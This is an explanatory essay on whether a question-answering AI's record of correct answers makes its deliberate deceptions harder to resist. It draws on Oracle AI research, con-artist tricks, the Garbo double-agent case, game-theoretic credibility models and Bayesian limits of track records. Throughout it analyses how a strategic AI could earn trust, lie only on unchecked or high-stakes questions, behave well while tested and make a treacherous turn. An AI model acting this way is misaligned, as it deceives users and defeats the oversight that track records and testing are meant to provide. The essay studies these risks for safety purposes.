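# Does an AI's record of correct answers make its misleading answers harder to resist?

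## What does it mean for a question-answering AI to earn its credibility?

In AI safety research, an Oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the design at length in *Thinking inside the box* and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

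The design appeals to its supporters because it seems to postpone the value alignment problem: nobody yet knows how to give a very capable machine goals that reliably match human interests. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) reports the supporters' argument that if the machine can only answer questions, people could use it before they have solved that problem, and could even ask it for help. A person would decide whether to act on each answer, so the protection is only as good as that person's judgement of the answers. Someone who has watched a machine be right for two years may not judge its next answer the way they judged its first.

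Many of today's AI assistants are not Oracles in the strict sense, because they also run software and act on their users' behalf. But people often use them as Oracles. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite 2025 figures showing that more than 700 million people a week used OpenAI's ChatGPT, and that most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance.

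### An answer is also an act

The basic objection to the Oracle is that its replies can change what readers do, and so change the world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an advanced Oracle could manipulate its users as a gifted con artist would. In their scenario, which Sarma and Hay reproduce, the Oracle offers a world free of poverty and disease, guesses each person's weaknesses and plays on rivalries between institutions. They add that even selfless people could be bribed, because the bribe can be something that benefits everybody. Alongside traps and social engineering, Armstrong (2013) listed a less dramatic hazard, that people might simply come to depend on the Oracle. That dependence could grow out of good answers, without any trickery.

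Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned the objection into a small formal model in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Someone asks the Oracle a question, and it picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one, labelled *e*, eventually leads to the Oracle's release, which carries the highest reward available. An Oracle that maximises reward and can tell which output is *e* will choose it, whatever the question.

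That conclusion follows from the assumptions, and depends mainly on the assumption that *e* exists, meaning that some string of words would get these readers to do this thing. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately adopt it as a worst case, and concede that nobody knows how easily answers manipulate people or what precautions users would take. They mention informal role-playing games in which the person playing the Oracle talked a supervisor into releasing it surprisingly often. Those games provide some evidence about the power of argument, but hardly any about the power of a long record of correct answers.

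The basic model covers a single question. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if reward accumulates over many questions, an Oracle might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination. A run of correct answers given only to make the last one believable would fit that pattern. Sarma and Hay's list of precautions includes resetting the Oracle after each question so that it cannot carry a plan forward, but a reset does not change how much the reader trusts it.

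An answer can even influence the outcome it is judged against. Armstrong and O'Rourke built a toy example with 26 fictional companies, in which publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the Oracle's prediction. A company on course for a profit of 6 makes 7.8 if the Oracle predicts 6. It follows that a forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would count as correct in the Oracle's record, although it raised the profit by three quarters. Their remedies are an Oracle rewarded only on answers that nobody reads and an Oracle restricted to a short list of replies.

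### Borrowed and earned authority

A thief who wears a security firm's uniform to take a shop's money is borrowing people's trust in the firm without its permission. Most borrowing of this kind is honest. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, gives the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, not because of any one engineer's ability. A badge, a degree and a famous employer all work this way. A deceiver who uses one of them can be caught if a suspicious person calls the institution to check.

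Earned authority comes from a history of being right. If an Oracle has correctly answered four hundred questions about a company's accounts, its authority rests on those answers and not on a credential that might be fake. An auditor who checked all four hundred would confirm every one. An investigation can discredit an ordinary con artist by exposing a false badge, but it would only make this Oracle more credible, even if the Oracle means harm.

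Psychologists have studied both sorts of authority, usually in different experiments. Jones and colleagues describe one tradition in which researchers tell participants whether a source is credible, and another, the judge-advisor experiments, in which a decision-maker takes advice over repeated rounds and can see how accurate the adviser is. Only the judge-advisor experiments let researchers study the effect of a record. Many everyday cases fall in between, as when a reader learns of an assistant's past correct answers from a published test score, or from a friend who says it is never wrong, and has to take the tester's or the friend's word for it.

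Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting an automated system into performance (what it does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Purpose includes whether the trusted party has a motive to lie. A history of correct answers is direct evidence only of performance. But Lee and See note that people draw inferences from one ground to another, so a system that has answered correctly for years can come to seem well-meaning too. A competent deceiver would benefit from that inference because its competence is real.

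### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

A question-answering AI's reliability is the share of its answers that are correct. Its record is the history of its right and wrong answers, as its readers know it. An Oracle can be right 99 times in 100 and still have no record for a reader who never learns how things turned out. That reader lacks ground-truth feedback, which is information from a source other than the answerer about whether an answer was correct. Feedback is easy to get on a checkable question, one whose answer the reader can test without trusting the answerer. For example, a reader can check a completed sudoku in a minute, but not a forecast for 2060.

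Trust is a reader's belief or attitude that the answerer will be right and well-meaning. A driver trusts a navigation app when she expects it to find her a good route. Reliance is what she does with the answer, such as taking the turn the app announces. Lee and See insist on separating the attitude from the behaviour because trust guides reliance but does not determine it. A driver may follow an app she thinks is poor when she is late and lost, or ignore one she thinks is excellent on a familiar drive home.

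Over-reliance means adopting a wrong answer, as when a driver takes a suggested turn onto a road that ends in a river. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, use a wider definition that also covers handing a system decisions it is not fit to make. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's mistaken diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting a correct answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes it as understudied and potentially just as harmful.

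Over-reliance is not always foolish. Suppose an Oracle answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, while a reader working alone would get 60 right. A reader who adopts every answer makes 2 mistakes instead of 40, yet both mistakes count as over-reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes a related criticism of the usual measures. They record only whether people adopted the AI's answers, so they don't distinguish rational reliance from blind compliance. An experiment can therefore show that people followed a wrong answer without showing that they reasoned badly.

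Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it, is more clearly a fault. The driver shows it when she passes a "road closed" sign and keeps going because the app still shows the road as open. Complacency is checking a machine less than its known failure rate warrants, as when the driver knows that the app's maps of this county are out of date but has stopped reading the road signs. The failure rate matters because someone who spot-checks one answer in a hundred from a system that almost never fails may be dividing her attention sensibly. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both faults and concluded that they overlap and that attention plays the central part in both.

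### Errors that happen and errors that someone chooses

Lee and See recount how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew failed to intervene as the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. The crew trusted the equipment too much, but the equipment had no stake in where the ship went and would have failed the same way in open ocean.

A strategic answerer tells the truth when that serves its aim and misleads when misleading serves it better. It can therefore wait for a good opportunity to mislead, such as a high-stakes question, a reader in a hurry, or a subject that nobody will ever check. A misleading answer is one chosen to produce a false belief or a harmful action, whether or not its statements are true. For example, an Oracle asked whether a bridge is safe could accurately describe the inspection the bridge passed in March and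 leave out the cracks that engineers found in June.

Research on automation mostly concerns failures like that of the *Royal Majesty*. Jones and colleagues came closer to the strategic case by instructing a language model to argue for assigned answers, some of them false, in a series of conversations. But the experimenters decided in which conversations the model would argue for false answers, and the model had no aim of its own to advance by first earning trust with truthful ones.

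Such experiments are still good evidence about readers. The same wrong answer from a usually accurate source looks identical to a reader whether it is accidental or deliberate, and people who stop checking will miss both kinds of error. But the experiments don't include an AI that chooses which questions to mislead people on and when, so they probably understate the danger. Accidental errors are often odd enough to notice, and they fall on easy questions as well as hard ones. The experiments could also overstate the danger, because a reader who suspects that an answerer has a motive may be more guarded than a volunteer who has no reason to suspect the navigation aid of having one.

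### The argument in three links

For a record to make a misleading answer harder to resist, each of the following has to hold:

1. The record of correct answers raises the reader's trust.
2. That trust extends to the next answer, including one of a kind that the reader has never been able to test.
3. Because of that trust, the reader checks the answer less, or resists it less after checking.

The argument fails if any of these fails. A record cannot raise trust if the reader never finds out which answers were right, or if the reader trusted the machine completely from the start. Trust may also be limited to some subjects. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it follows the capabilities of a system's separate parts, and a reader with trust of that sort might believe an Oracle about tax law but doubt it about politics. Trust also doesn't always change behaviour. If a hospital requires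 a second signature on every prescription, each one gets checked however much the staff trust the first prescriber.

Checking an AI's answers less is also a different problem from resisting them less. Readers who don't check a misleading answer can't catch the error. But even readers who check may find a real objection and then dismiss it because the AI has been right every other time they disagreed. Making people check would fix the first problem but do little about the second.

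Opinions differ on how strongly a record of correct answers builds trust in an AI, and how strongly that trust makes its misleading answers harder to resist. Some worry that earned trust lowers people's guard because it is reasonable to rely on a source whose answers they have seen prove correct. Jones and colleagues argue that if use builds trust, experiments in which people use an unfamiliar AI once will underestimate how much it can sway regular users. But if people learn from experience how far to trust a system, they argue, the same experiments will overestimate its influence.

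Sceptics argue that a record may add little, because people rely heavily on AI before it has shown them anything. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance began high and fell only when participants saw evidence of error. Sceptics also argue that trust based on performance alone may be brittle. Lee and See cite research on personal relationships in which trust based on understanding someone's motives proved less fragile than trust based only on their reliability, so an Oracle known only by its score could lose its credibility after one visible mistake. A strategic Oracle could avoid that loss by giving misleading answers only to questions that nobody can check, whereas an accurate one that errs by accident will sooner or later do so on a question that somebody can check.

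## Why would a deceiver tell the truth first?

Human deceivers have also given people correct information to prepare them for a later lie, and some kept this up for years. Some of them knew the answers, so they earned their authority as an accurate Oracle would, although con artists are usually thought to have to fake it. Others built their records by hiding their failures or by controlling the events that made their answers look right.

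### An early win

Maurer, an English professor, recorded the methods and slang of American swindlers in *The Big Con* (1940). One of their terms was "the convincer", a win that the gang lets the victim have before it tries to take a large sum.

CrimeReads' *The Evolution and Art of the Big Con* describes how gangs in Denver worked around 1920. A "roper" befriended a tourist and steered him to a "spieler", who told him about a sure way to make money on the stock market. The three went to a stock exchange, where the tourist handed his stake to a manager and won. He then raised all the money he could and came back to bet it. At the last moment something went wrong and he lost the money, and a fight or some other drama hurried him out the door.

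The gang staged the victim's wins. Everyone else in the exchange was an accomplice, so the gang could make the tip come true. A cautious man who tested the scheme with a small bet would have got the same encouragement as a reckless one. The win also cost the gang little. CrimeReads calls the winnings illusory, and the victim was likely to hand back any cash he did pocket, along with the rest of his savings. The gang must have spent far more on the premises, the cast and protection money for the police.

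The convincer fits the usual view fairly well, because the victim put his trust in a fake institution. Swindlers arranged the loss as carefully as the win, and because it looked like bad luck, some victims never realised they had been cheated. James Norfleet, a Texas rancher, lost $20,000 to one gang and soon afterwards lost another $25,000 to them in the same scheme.

### Ten correct letters

A second trick needs no fake exchange. A swindler writes to 1,024 people about a stock, telling half that it will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct prediction, and splits them the same way. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row, each dated before the event, and the swindler offers to sell that person an eleventh.

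By then he has sent 2,046 letters, and exactly half of them were right, which is no better than chance. But the last recipient knows only about the ten correct letters she received. He could also stop after five rounds, when 32 people have each seen five correct predictions. That would give him more victims, though each would have less reason to trust him.

The record in this case is selected. Nothing in the ten letters is false or backdated, so recipients can discover the fraud only by comparing their letters. The swindler pays for postage but has no valuable truth to give away.

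There is little evidence that people have run the scheme at scale. A contributor to *Brain teaser*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, calls it the classic sportsbook scam and describes a version that follows a baseball team through a season. They point out that it needs either a short run of events or a very large mailing list. This is folklore rather than a documented case, though the arithmetic is sound.

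### Garbo and the price of true reports

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British codenamed Garbo, was closer to an answerer who earns trust. During the Second World War MI5, Britain's security service, caught German spies in Britain and had many of them go on reporting to Germany under British control. The fullest inside account is by Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, which he wrote as an official report in 1945. Masterman, an Oxford historian, ran the Twenty Committee, which decided what these double agents could tell the Germans. (Twenty in Roman numerals is XX, a double cross.)

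Masterman believed that a long period of truthful reporting usually has to come before the lie. The committee's first instructions were to keep the agents "sufficiently well fed with accurate information" to hold the enemy's confidence, according to HistoryNet. But true reports could do harm: if an agent gave the location of an aircraft factory, German aircraft might bomb it the following week. The committee therefore met weekly to weigh the harm from each true report against what the agent might achieve later. Masterman considered a new double agent a liability for months and often for years.

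Telling the truth did the British less harm than this suggests. Masterman says that MI5 established many agents without giving away anything especially secret, and that the Germans sent about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945 to pay for what they thought was their own spy network. The British also found ways to send true information that the Germans couldn't use. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo reported that a convoy had left the river Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, his letter carried a postmark from well before the landings, but his handlers timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay and that his last reports had been "magnificent".

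Sometimes the truth was too damaging to send, even late. One of Garbo's invented sub-agents lived in Liverpool, where he could hardly have missed the preparations for those landings. The British made up a long illness and death for him and put a death notice in the *Liverpool Daily Post*. The Germans sent their sympathy to the widow.

The Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944 and wanted the Germans to believe that a larger attack would follow near Calais. Garbo had told his German contacts to listen for an urgent message at 3 a.m. that day, when he would report that troops were leaving for France. The German operator was not listening at that hour, so the warning had no military value, but Garbo got credit for trying. He told the lie on 9 June, in a long report claiming that the Allies had had 75 divisions in Britain at the time of the landings, when the true figure was about 50. He added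 that an army group in south-east England, which in fact existed largely on paper, had not yet moved, and that Normandy must therefore be a diversion.

MI5 says that the deception kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais through July and August. Masterman makes a narrower claim, that about seven divisions the Germans would have been expected to send to the Normandy front stayed near Calais for a fortnight. He adds that the double agents were only one channel, alongside fake radio traffic, dummy landing craft and real troop movements. Hitler had also expected the attack at Calais all along. Garbo's record may have mattered a great deal, but nobody can tell from the outcome how much it contributed.

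Masterman's account of how the true and false reports fitted together is better evidence. The agents had reported on real units as well as imaginary ones. As the real units reached France, the Germans could confirm from prisoners that the agents had identified them correctly. According to Masterman, this made the Germans more willing to believe the same agents about the units they said were still in England, including the imaginary ones.

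### When invention was enough

Garbo's record also included false reports, which complicates the story. He spent his first nine months as a German spy in Lisbon, pretending to be in England and working from a guidebook, a map and an out-of-date railway timetable. In *Operation Fortitude*, Tavares (2001) counts 39 invented reports from this period. In one, Garbo claimed to have met men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine. In another, he described a nonexistent convoy bound for Malta, which the Germans made elaborate preparations to intercept. Even after he moved to London, his misinformation included an imaginary network of caves in southern England, according to The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*.

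The Germans trusted him in Lisbon because he told them roughly what they expected to hear and they had few ways to check it. Masterman describes another informant, Ostro, who based his reports on rumour and guesswork, with no British help, and still found believers in Berlin. A German spymaster would also defend his own agents against almost any doubt, because his prestige, and presumably his income, depended on their reputation.

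Garbo's record was therefore partly real and partly invented. He needed true reports where the Germans could check them, as they could with prisoners in France, but a plausible story was often enough where they couldn't. A deceiver who can't be caught has little reason to build a truthful record.

### Friend or enemy

Economists have studied when a deceiver benefits from telling the truth now in order to lie later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) started this work with a model in which a receiver makes a series of decisions and depends on a sender for the facts. The receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite.

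In each round, both sides see how much is at stake. The sender learns which of two things is true and reports one of them, honestly or not. The receiver acts on the report or ignores it, then learns the truth. A friend always reports honestly, so one lie proves the sender is an enemy, and the receiver disregards everything the sender says from then on.

A single round shows why an enemy would want a good reputation. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and the receiver thinks there is an 80% chance that the sender is a friend. An enemy should lie. The receiver knows this could happen, but the report still has an 80% chance of being true, so she acts on it. If the sender is an enemy, she makes the wrong decision.

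Now suppose the receiver thinks there is only a 30% chance that the sender is a friend. If enemies always lied, 70% of reports would be false, and she should believe the opposite of whatever she heard. But then an enemy would gain by telling the truth. The only stable arrangement is for enemies to lie five times out of seven, which makes a report true exactly half the time. She then learns nothing from it and can ignore it. An enemy can do harm only if the receiver already thinks he is more likely to be a friend than not.

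Masterman worried about the same thing before the Normandy landings. He wrote that if the Germans saw through an agent, they might read the agent's messages "in reverse" and work out the true target.

An enemy has something to lose when many rounds remain. In the model's equilibrium, he tells the truth as long as the current question matters little compared with what he could gain later. He lies when a question is important enough, and on questions in between he may lie only some of the time. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own. Morris (1997) describes the truthful answers as investing in a reputation and the lies as exploiting it. A truthful answer raises the receiver's opinion of the sender only if an enemy would sometimes have lied on the same question, so telling the truth on trivial questions does very little for the sender's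 reputation.

Sobel assumes that the friend is always honest. In a later version of the model, Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, let the friend worry about reputation too and found that the friend may also lie. He gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but whose honest finding on one policy matches what racists recommend. If she reports it, the policy-maker will trust her less on everything else, so she may suppress it for the policy-maker's own good. If she cares enough about her future influence, her advice carries no information. A well-meaning Oracle could likewise suppress a true answer because it sounds like one that a manipulative Oracle would give.

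### Lies that pass for mistakes

In Sobel's model, a deceiver can profit from lying only once, because the receiver always learns the truth and an honest sender is never wrong. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, dropped the second condition to study company insiders and financial gurus, whose private information is good but imperfect. Because even an honest guru is sometimes wrong, a wrong forecast doesn't prove dishonesty. Benabou and Laroque showed that an opportunist can therefore repeatedly move prices with false statements without the public ever becoming certain that the opportunist is dishonest.

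In a made-up example, investors see an 80% chance that a guru is honest. They believe that an honest guru's forecasts are wrong 10% of the time and a dishonest guru's half the time. One wrong forecast lowers their estimate to 44%. Three correct forecasts then raise it to 82%, slightly above where it started. If they believed that honest gurus were never wrong, the first wrong forecast would lower the estimate to zero, and no number of correct ones could restore it.

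Someone who kept score for long enough would still notice that the guru is wrong half the time. The opportunist can avoid detection for longer by lying less often, but would also gain less.

The double agents had the same kind of cover. Masterman had always expected the great deception to leave them all "blown sky high", and some of his colleagues wanted to shut the system down in the summer of 1944 because they assumed it had. But the Germans seem to have concluded that the Allies had meant to attack Calais and dropped the plan because Normandy went so well. On that reading Garbo had made no mistake, and on 29 July they told him he had won the Iron Cross.

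The agent Bronx was more plainly wrong, and the Germans still kept her on. She had arranged a code with them in which she would telegraph Lisbon for money for her dentist, and the sum would show where the Allies were about to land. On 15 May 1944 she asked for £50, which meant the Bay of Biscay in about a month. She explained by letter that a slightly drunk officer had told her. The Allies landed in Normandy instead, but an honest spy could also have believed the officer, so the mistake didn't prove she was deceiving the Germans. In March 1945 they sent her a new list of sums, from £30 for southern Sweden to £100 for a combined attack near Berlin and on the German coast.

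A deceptive Oracle may mislead its readers more easily if its record is slightly imperfect than if it is flawless. If it had never been wrong on anything its readers could check, a single false answer would stand out. Readers of an Oracle that is wrong once in a hundred answers are used to occasional errors, so they can mistake a deliberate one for another of the same sort.

### When to lie and when to wait

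This illustration combines these ideas in a calculation much simpler than either economic model. Suppose being believed is worth *v* to a deceiver in each period, and the deceiver values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Being believed in every period from the next one onward is then worth δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* + …, which adds up to δ*v*/(1 − δ).

A lie told now brings a gain *G* over what the truth would have brought. With probability *d* the reader detects it and never believes the deceiver again. The lie pays if

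*G* > *d* · δ*v*/(1 − δ).

If *v* = 1 and δ = 0.95, future credibility is worth 19. If the reader detects half of all lies, a lie is worth the risk only when it gains the deceiver more than 9.5. With a δ of 0.99, the gain would have to exceed 49.5. A deceiver who cares little about the future, with a δ of 0.5, would lie for any gain above 0.5.

The chance of detection matters just as much. With δ back at 0.95, the threshold is 19 if the reader catches every lie, 1.9 if she catches one in ten and 0.19 if she catches one in a hundred. As that chance falls to zero, so does the threshold. A strategic answerer would therefore lie only for a large gain on questions that readers can check, and for any gain on questions they can't.

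The calculation simplifies by treating *v* as constant and assuming that an undetected lie arouses no suspicion, but it fits the behaviour of the British quite well. Credibility was useful to them every week, even when they told no lies, because the questions the Germans put to their agents revealed German plans. When the Germans stopped asking about beach defences, for example, the British could conclude that Germany had given up on invading. By June 1944 the gain from one lie was enormous, and the war seemed likely to end soon, so future credibility was worth less.

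### The treacherous turn

Bostrom described a similar pattern for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the treacherous turn. An AI with harmful aims behaves cooperatively while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it acts on those aims without warning. Good behaviour during testing would then be poor evidence of good aims, because an AI with bad aims would behave just as well.

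Sobel's enemy lies when a question is important enough to be worth losing his reputation over, but Bostrom's AI turns when it no longer needs a reputation, which in the calculation means that *v* has dropped to zero. An Oracle works only through its readers, so it will keep needing their trust unless some answer first gets it released or gives it other powers. Its turn would have to be an answer that people believed, so a record of correct answers would be worth more to it than to a machine that could use force.

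However, building credibility makes sense only for an answerer that cares about later answers. Garbo's handlers could give up small gains in 1942 because they were thinking about the invasion of France. By contrast, an Oracle whose developers reward it only for answering each question well may have no long-term aim that a reputation could serve.

Under this reply, the Oracle would have no reason to wait before lying, but it might still lie. If δ is zero, the threshold is also zero, and an Oracle that gained anything by misleading its reader would do so immediately. For example, if its developers rewarded it for answers that users like, it would gain from a pleasing falsehood on the first question. On this argument, an Oracle is safe only if it gains nothing from false answers, and that depends on how well its developers can tell a correct answer from an attractive one. A short horizon would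 still help, because an Oracle that lies as soon as it benefits from lying is more likely to get caught in early testing than one that waits for years.

The reply also works only if training gives the Oracle the aim its developers intended. Correct answers alone can't confirm this, because an Oracle with a hidden long-term aim would give the same answers until it began to deceive.

The long-run aim doesn't have to be the Oracle's. Garbo's sub-agents were invented and had no aims, yet the Germans trusted them. When Pujol went into hiding after a security scare in 1944, MI5 officers ran the network under the name of an imaginary deputy, and MI5 says the Germans came to regard him as an able substitute. The Germans trusted the channel, so whoever controlled it could use that trust. Similarly, an Oracle with no plans of its own could answer honestly for years, and its owner, or a thief who had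 gained control of it, could still alter a single important answer.

### How an Oracle would differ from Garbo

So some human deceivers have earned trust by being right, as a deceptive Oracle would, instead of only faking authority. But each of the human cases still had something fake in it that an outsider could have found. The Denver gangs had a false exchange, the letter-writer had a thousand recipients who could have talked to each other, and Garbo had 27 sub-agents who did not exist. The British deception was nearly exposed in May 1944, when the Germans seized one of their own intelligence officers, codenamed Artist, who had been helping the British and knew enough to expose several of the double agents. Masterman thought that only the timing of the landings saved the deception. An accurate Oracle would need no invented sub-agents or accomplices, and would have to hide only its own aim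 or its owner's.

An Oracle would also give up much less by telling the truth. Every accurate report from Garbo gave the Germans real information, so the British had to limit what they sent. People use an Oracle because its answers are correct, so a strategic one would lose nothing by giving them, and would have no need to delay its letters or kill off a fictional sub-agent in Liverpool. The stock-tip swindler lost 1,023 of his 1,024 readers to convince one, while an Oracle that was right every time would keep them all.

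## What does a perfect record prove about the next answer?

Suppose a reader has asked an Oracle 300 questions, checked every answer and found them all correct. She can't check the answer to her next question. The Oracle could make a mistake, or it could mislead her deliberately, having answered correctly before only because she could check. Her 300 checks are good evidence about the risk of a mistake, but they may be no evidence about whether the Oracle would deliberately mislead her when she can't check.

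### Three hundred correct answers

Surgeons have a similar problem, because an operation that has never harmed a patient still might. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give a formula for such cases, which they credit to Hanley. If *n* patients have had the operation without a complication, and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% limit on the complication rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For an Oracle that has made no errors, the same limit on the error rate is about 3% after 100 answers, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000.

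The rule gives the highest error rate at which a source would still have a 5% chance of such a good run. A source with error rate *p* gets *n* answers right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, it would answer 300 questions without a mistake only 4.9% of the time, and less often at higher error rates. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

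The 1% is an upper limit, so the reader's best guess should be lower. One common method starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 300 correct answers, it gives a 1 in 302 chance that the next answer is wrong. Another standard method starts by giving extra weight to very low and very high rates, and gives a 1 in 602 chance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) treats such disagreements as a reason to start from real knowledge instead. For an Oracle, that might be how often similar systems fail.

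Both the ceiling and the best guess assume that question 301 comes from the same mix of questions as the first 300. A surgeon who has safely removed 300 appendixes from healthy adults can't conclude that the risk is below 1% for a frail 90-year-old man. If the reader's 300 questions were about tax law and the next is about a drug dose, the rule sets no limit on the risk that the next answer is wrong. The rule also sets no limit if she asked the same question in 300 slightly different ways, since a single fact could answer them all.

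An accurate Oracle can fail her here without any bad intent. People check the answers that are easy to check, and those may also be the ones that are easy to get right. A strategic answerer would exploit this deliberately. It could mislead her on one question in 10,000, an error rate far below the ceiling, and choose the question on which she was about to stake her company.

### Competence and honesty

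A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to revise a belief when new evidence comes in. She divides how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true by how likely it would be if the belief were false, then multiplies her earlier odds by that ratio. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the Oracle is a strategic answerer that tells the truth whenever anyone is checking, and that otherwise it is honest and accurate. Either kind of Oracle would get all 300 checked answers right, so her suspicion should still be 5% afterwards, and the same would be true after three million correct answers.

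By contrast, if a careless source is wrong 10% of the time, its chance of getting 300 answers right in a row is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. However strongly the reader suspected carelessness at the start, she can now dismiss that suspicion.

A perfect record can give a reader reason to trust the next answer more and also to be slightly more suspicious of the Oracle's motives. Suppose she started by giving 75% to an honest and accurate Oracle, 20% to a careless one and 5% to a strategic one. After 300 correct answers, the careless Oracle is almost ruled out, and the other two split its 20% in proportion to their starting probabilities. The honest Oracle rises to 93.75% and the strategic one to 6.25%.

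A perfect record thus proves competence far better than honesty. An anonymous 1699 essay, reprinted in Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), rated people who bring news by their integrity and their ability, which included both understanding the news and remembering it. Every question a reader checks tests the source's ability, but it tests integrity only if a dishonest source would sometimes have lied on it. Truthful answers improve a sender's reputation in Sobel's model under the same condition.

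Some records do meet that condition, but they are weaker evidence when a strategic Oracle would mislead the reader more rarely. Suppose the Oracle can't tell which questions she will check. If a strategic Oracle would mislead her on 1 question in 100, it would pass all 300 checks only 4.9% of the time, so a clean record should cut her suspicion from 5% to about 0.3%. If it would mislead her on only 1 question in 10,000, it would pass them all 97% of the time, and her suspicion should fall only to 4.9%.

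A model may recognize when it is being tested, which weakens any record that developers gather by testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports increased signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation.

### How a novice can recognise an expert

The calculations so far depend on the reader being able to tell whether the Oracle's answers are correct, but people consult experts on matters they don't understand. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the best of the five.

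Goldman argues that a novice can check some of an expert's past answers without having the expert's knowledge, because a question can be out of a novice's reach at one time and easy at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can conclude that the astronomer has some special knowledge, without learning any astronomy.

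The same reasoning applies to a mechanic who says which repair will fix an air conditioner. Luck is a poor explanation in such cases because the questions have many possible answers. For a doctor, picking the right drug from tens of thousands is much harder than calling a coin toss. An Oracle could build up this kind of record quickly, and its readers would be right to conclude that it knows things they don't.

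But some answers can never be checked directly. Nobody will ever observe how a company would have done under a merger it turned down. On Goldman's argument, a novice can infer from an expert's record that the expert has a fund of information and a method for using it. A good record on mergers that went ahead is therefore some evidence of competence on the one that didn't, but only of competence. People may extend their trust much further.

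Goldman treats honesty separately. If two people contradict each other and only one of them has a reason to lie, he says, that person's credibility suffers badly. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap shows why a novice would want to know who paid, however skilled the researchers, though it doesn't prove that anyone lied, because the companies may have paid for research on more promising drugs. A reader can also ask about the interests of an Oracle's owner, but she can't look up whether the Oracle has a hidden aim of its own.

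Asking a second source may not help either. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Because they would agree with him even if he were wrong, their agreement is no evidence that he is right. Similarly, a reader gains little by asking a second copy of the same Oracle. The copy might catch a random error, but it would share any hidden aim and most of the first copy's gaps in knowledge.

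### Claims that are hard to believe

A record matters most when the next answer is something the reader would otherwise reject. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argued that people's only reason to trust testimony is their experience that what witnesses report usually matches the facts. Trust should therefore vary with the witness, and Hume lists having a stake in the matter among the grounds for suspicion. Trust should also vary with the claim, because experience of how the world works can count against a report, even one from a witness who has proved honest before. The Romans had a saying for this, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato", who was famous for his integrity.

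Hume's example of a reasonable doubter is an Indian prince who had never seen ice and refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume thought he had reasoned well and needed very strong testimony to change his mind. An Oracle with a long record of correct answers could provide such testimony. If the Oracle has much more knowledge than its readers, some of its true answers will seem as implausible to them as frost did to the prince, and readers who dismissed every strange answer would lose much of what makes the Oracle useful.

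We can calculate how strong the testimony has to be. Suppose a yes-or-no claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true before anyone consults the Oracle, and the Oracle is equally likely to be wrong whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". The table shows what would happen if people asked it about a million such claims, of which 1,000 are true. The last column uses the rule of three to show how many correct answers in a row a reader would need to see to conclude that the error rate is below the one in that row.

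| Reliability | True claims that get a "yes" | False claims that get a "yes" | Chance that a "yes" is right | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | about 1,000 | about 100 | 91% | 30,000 |

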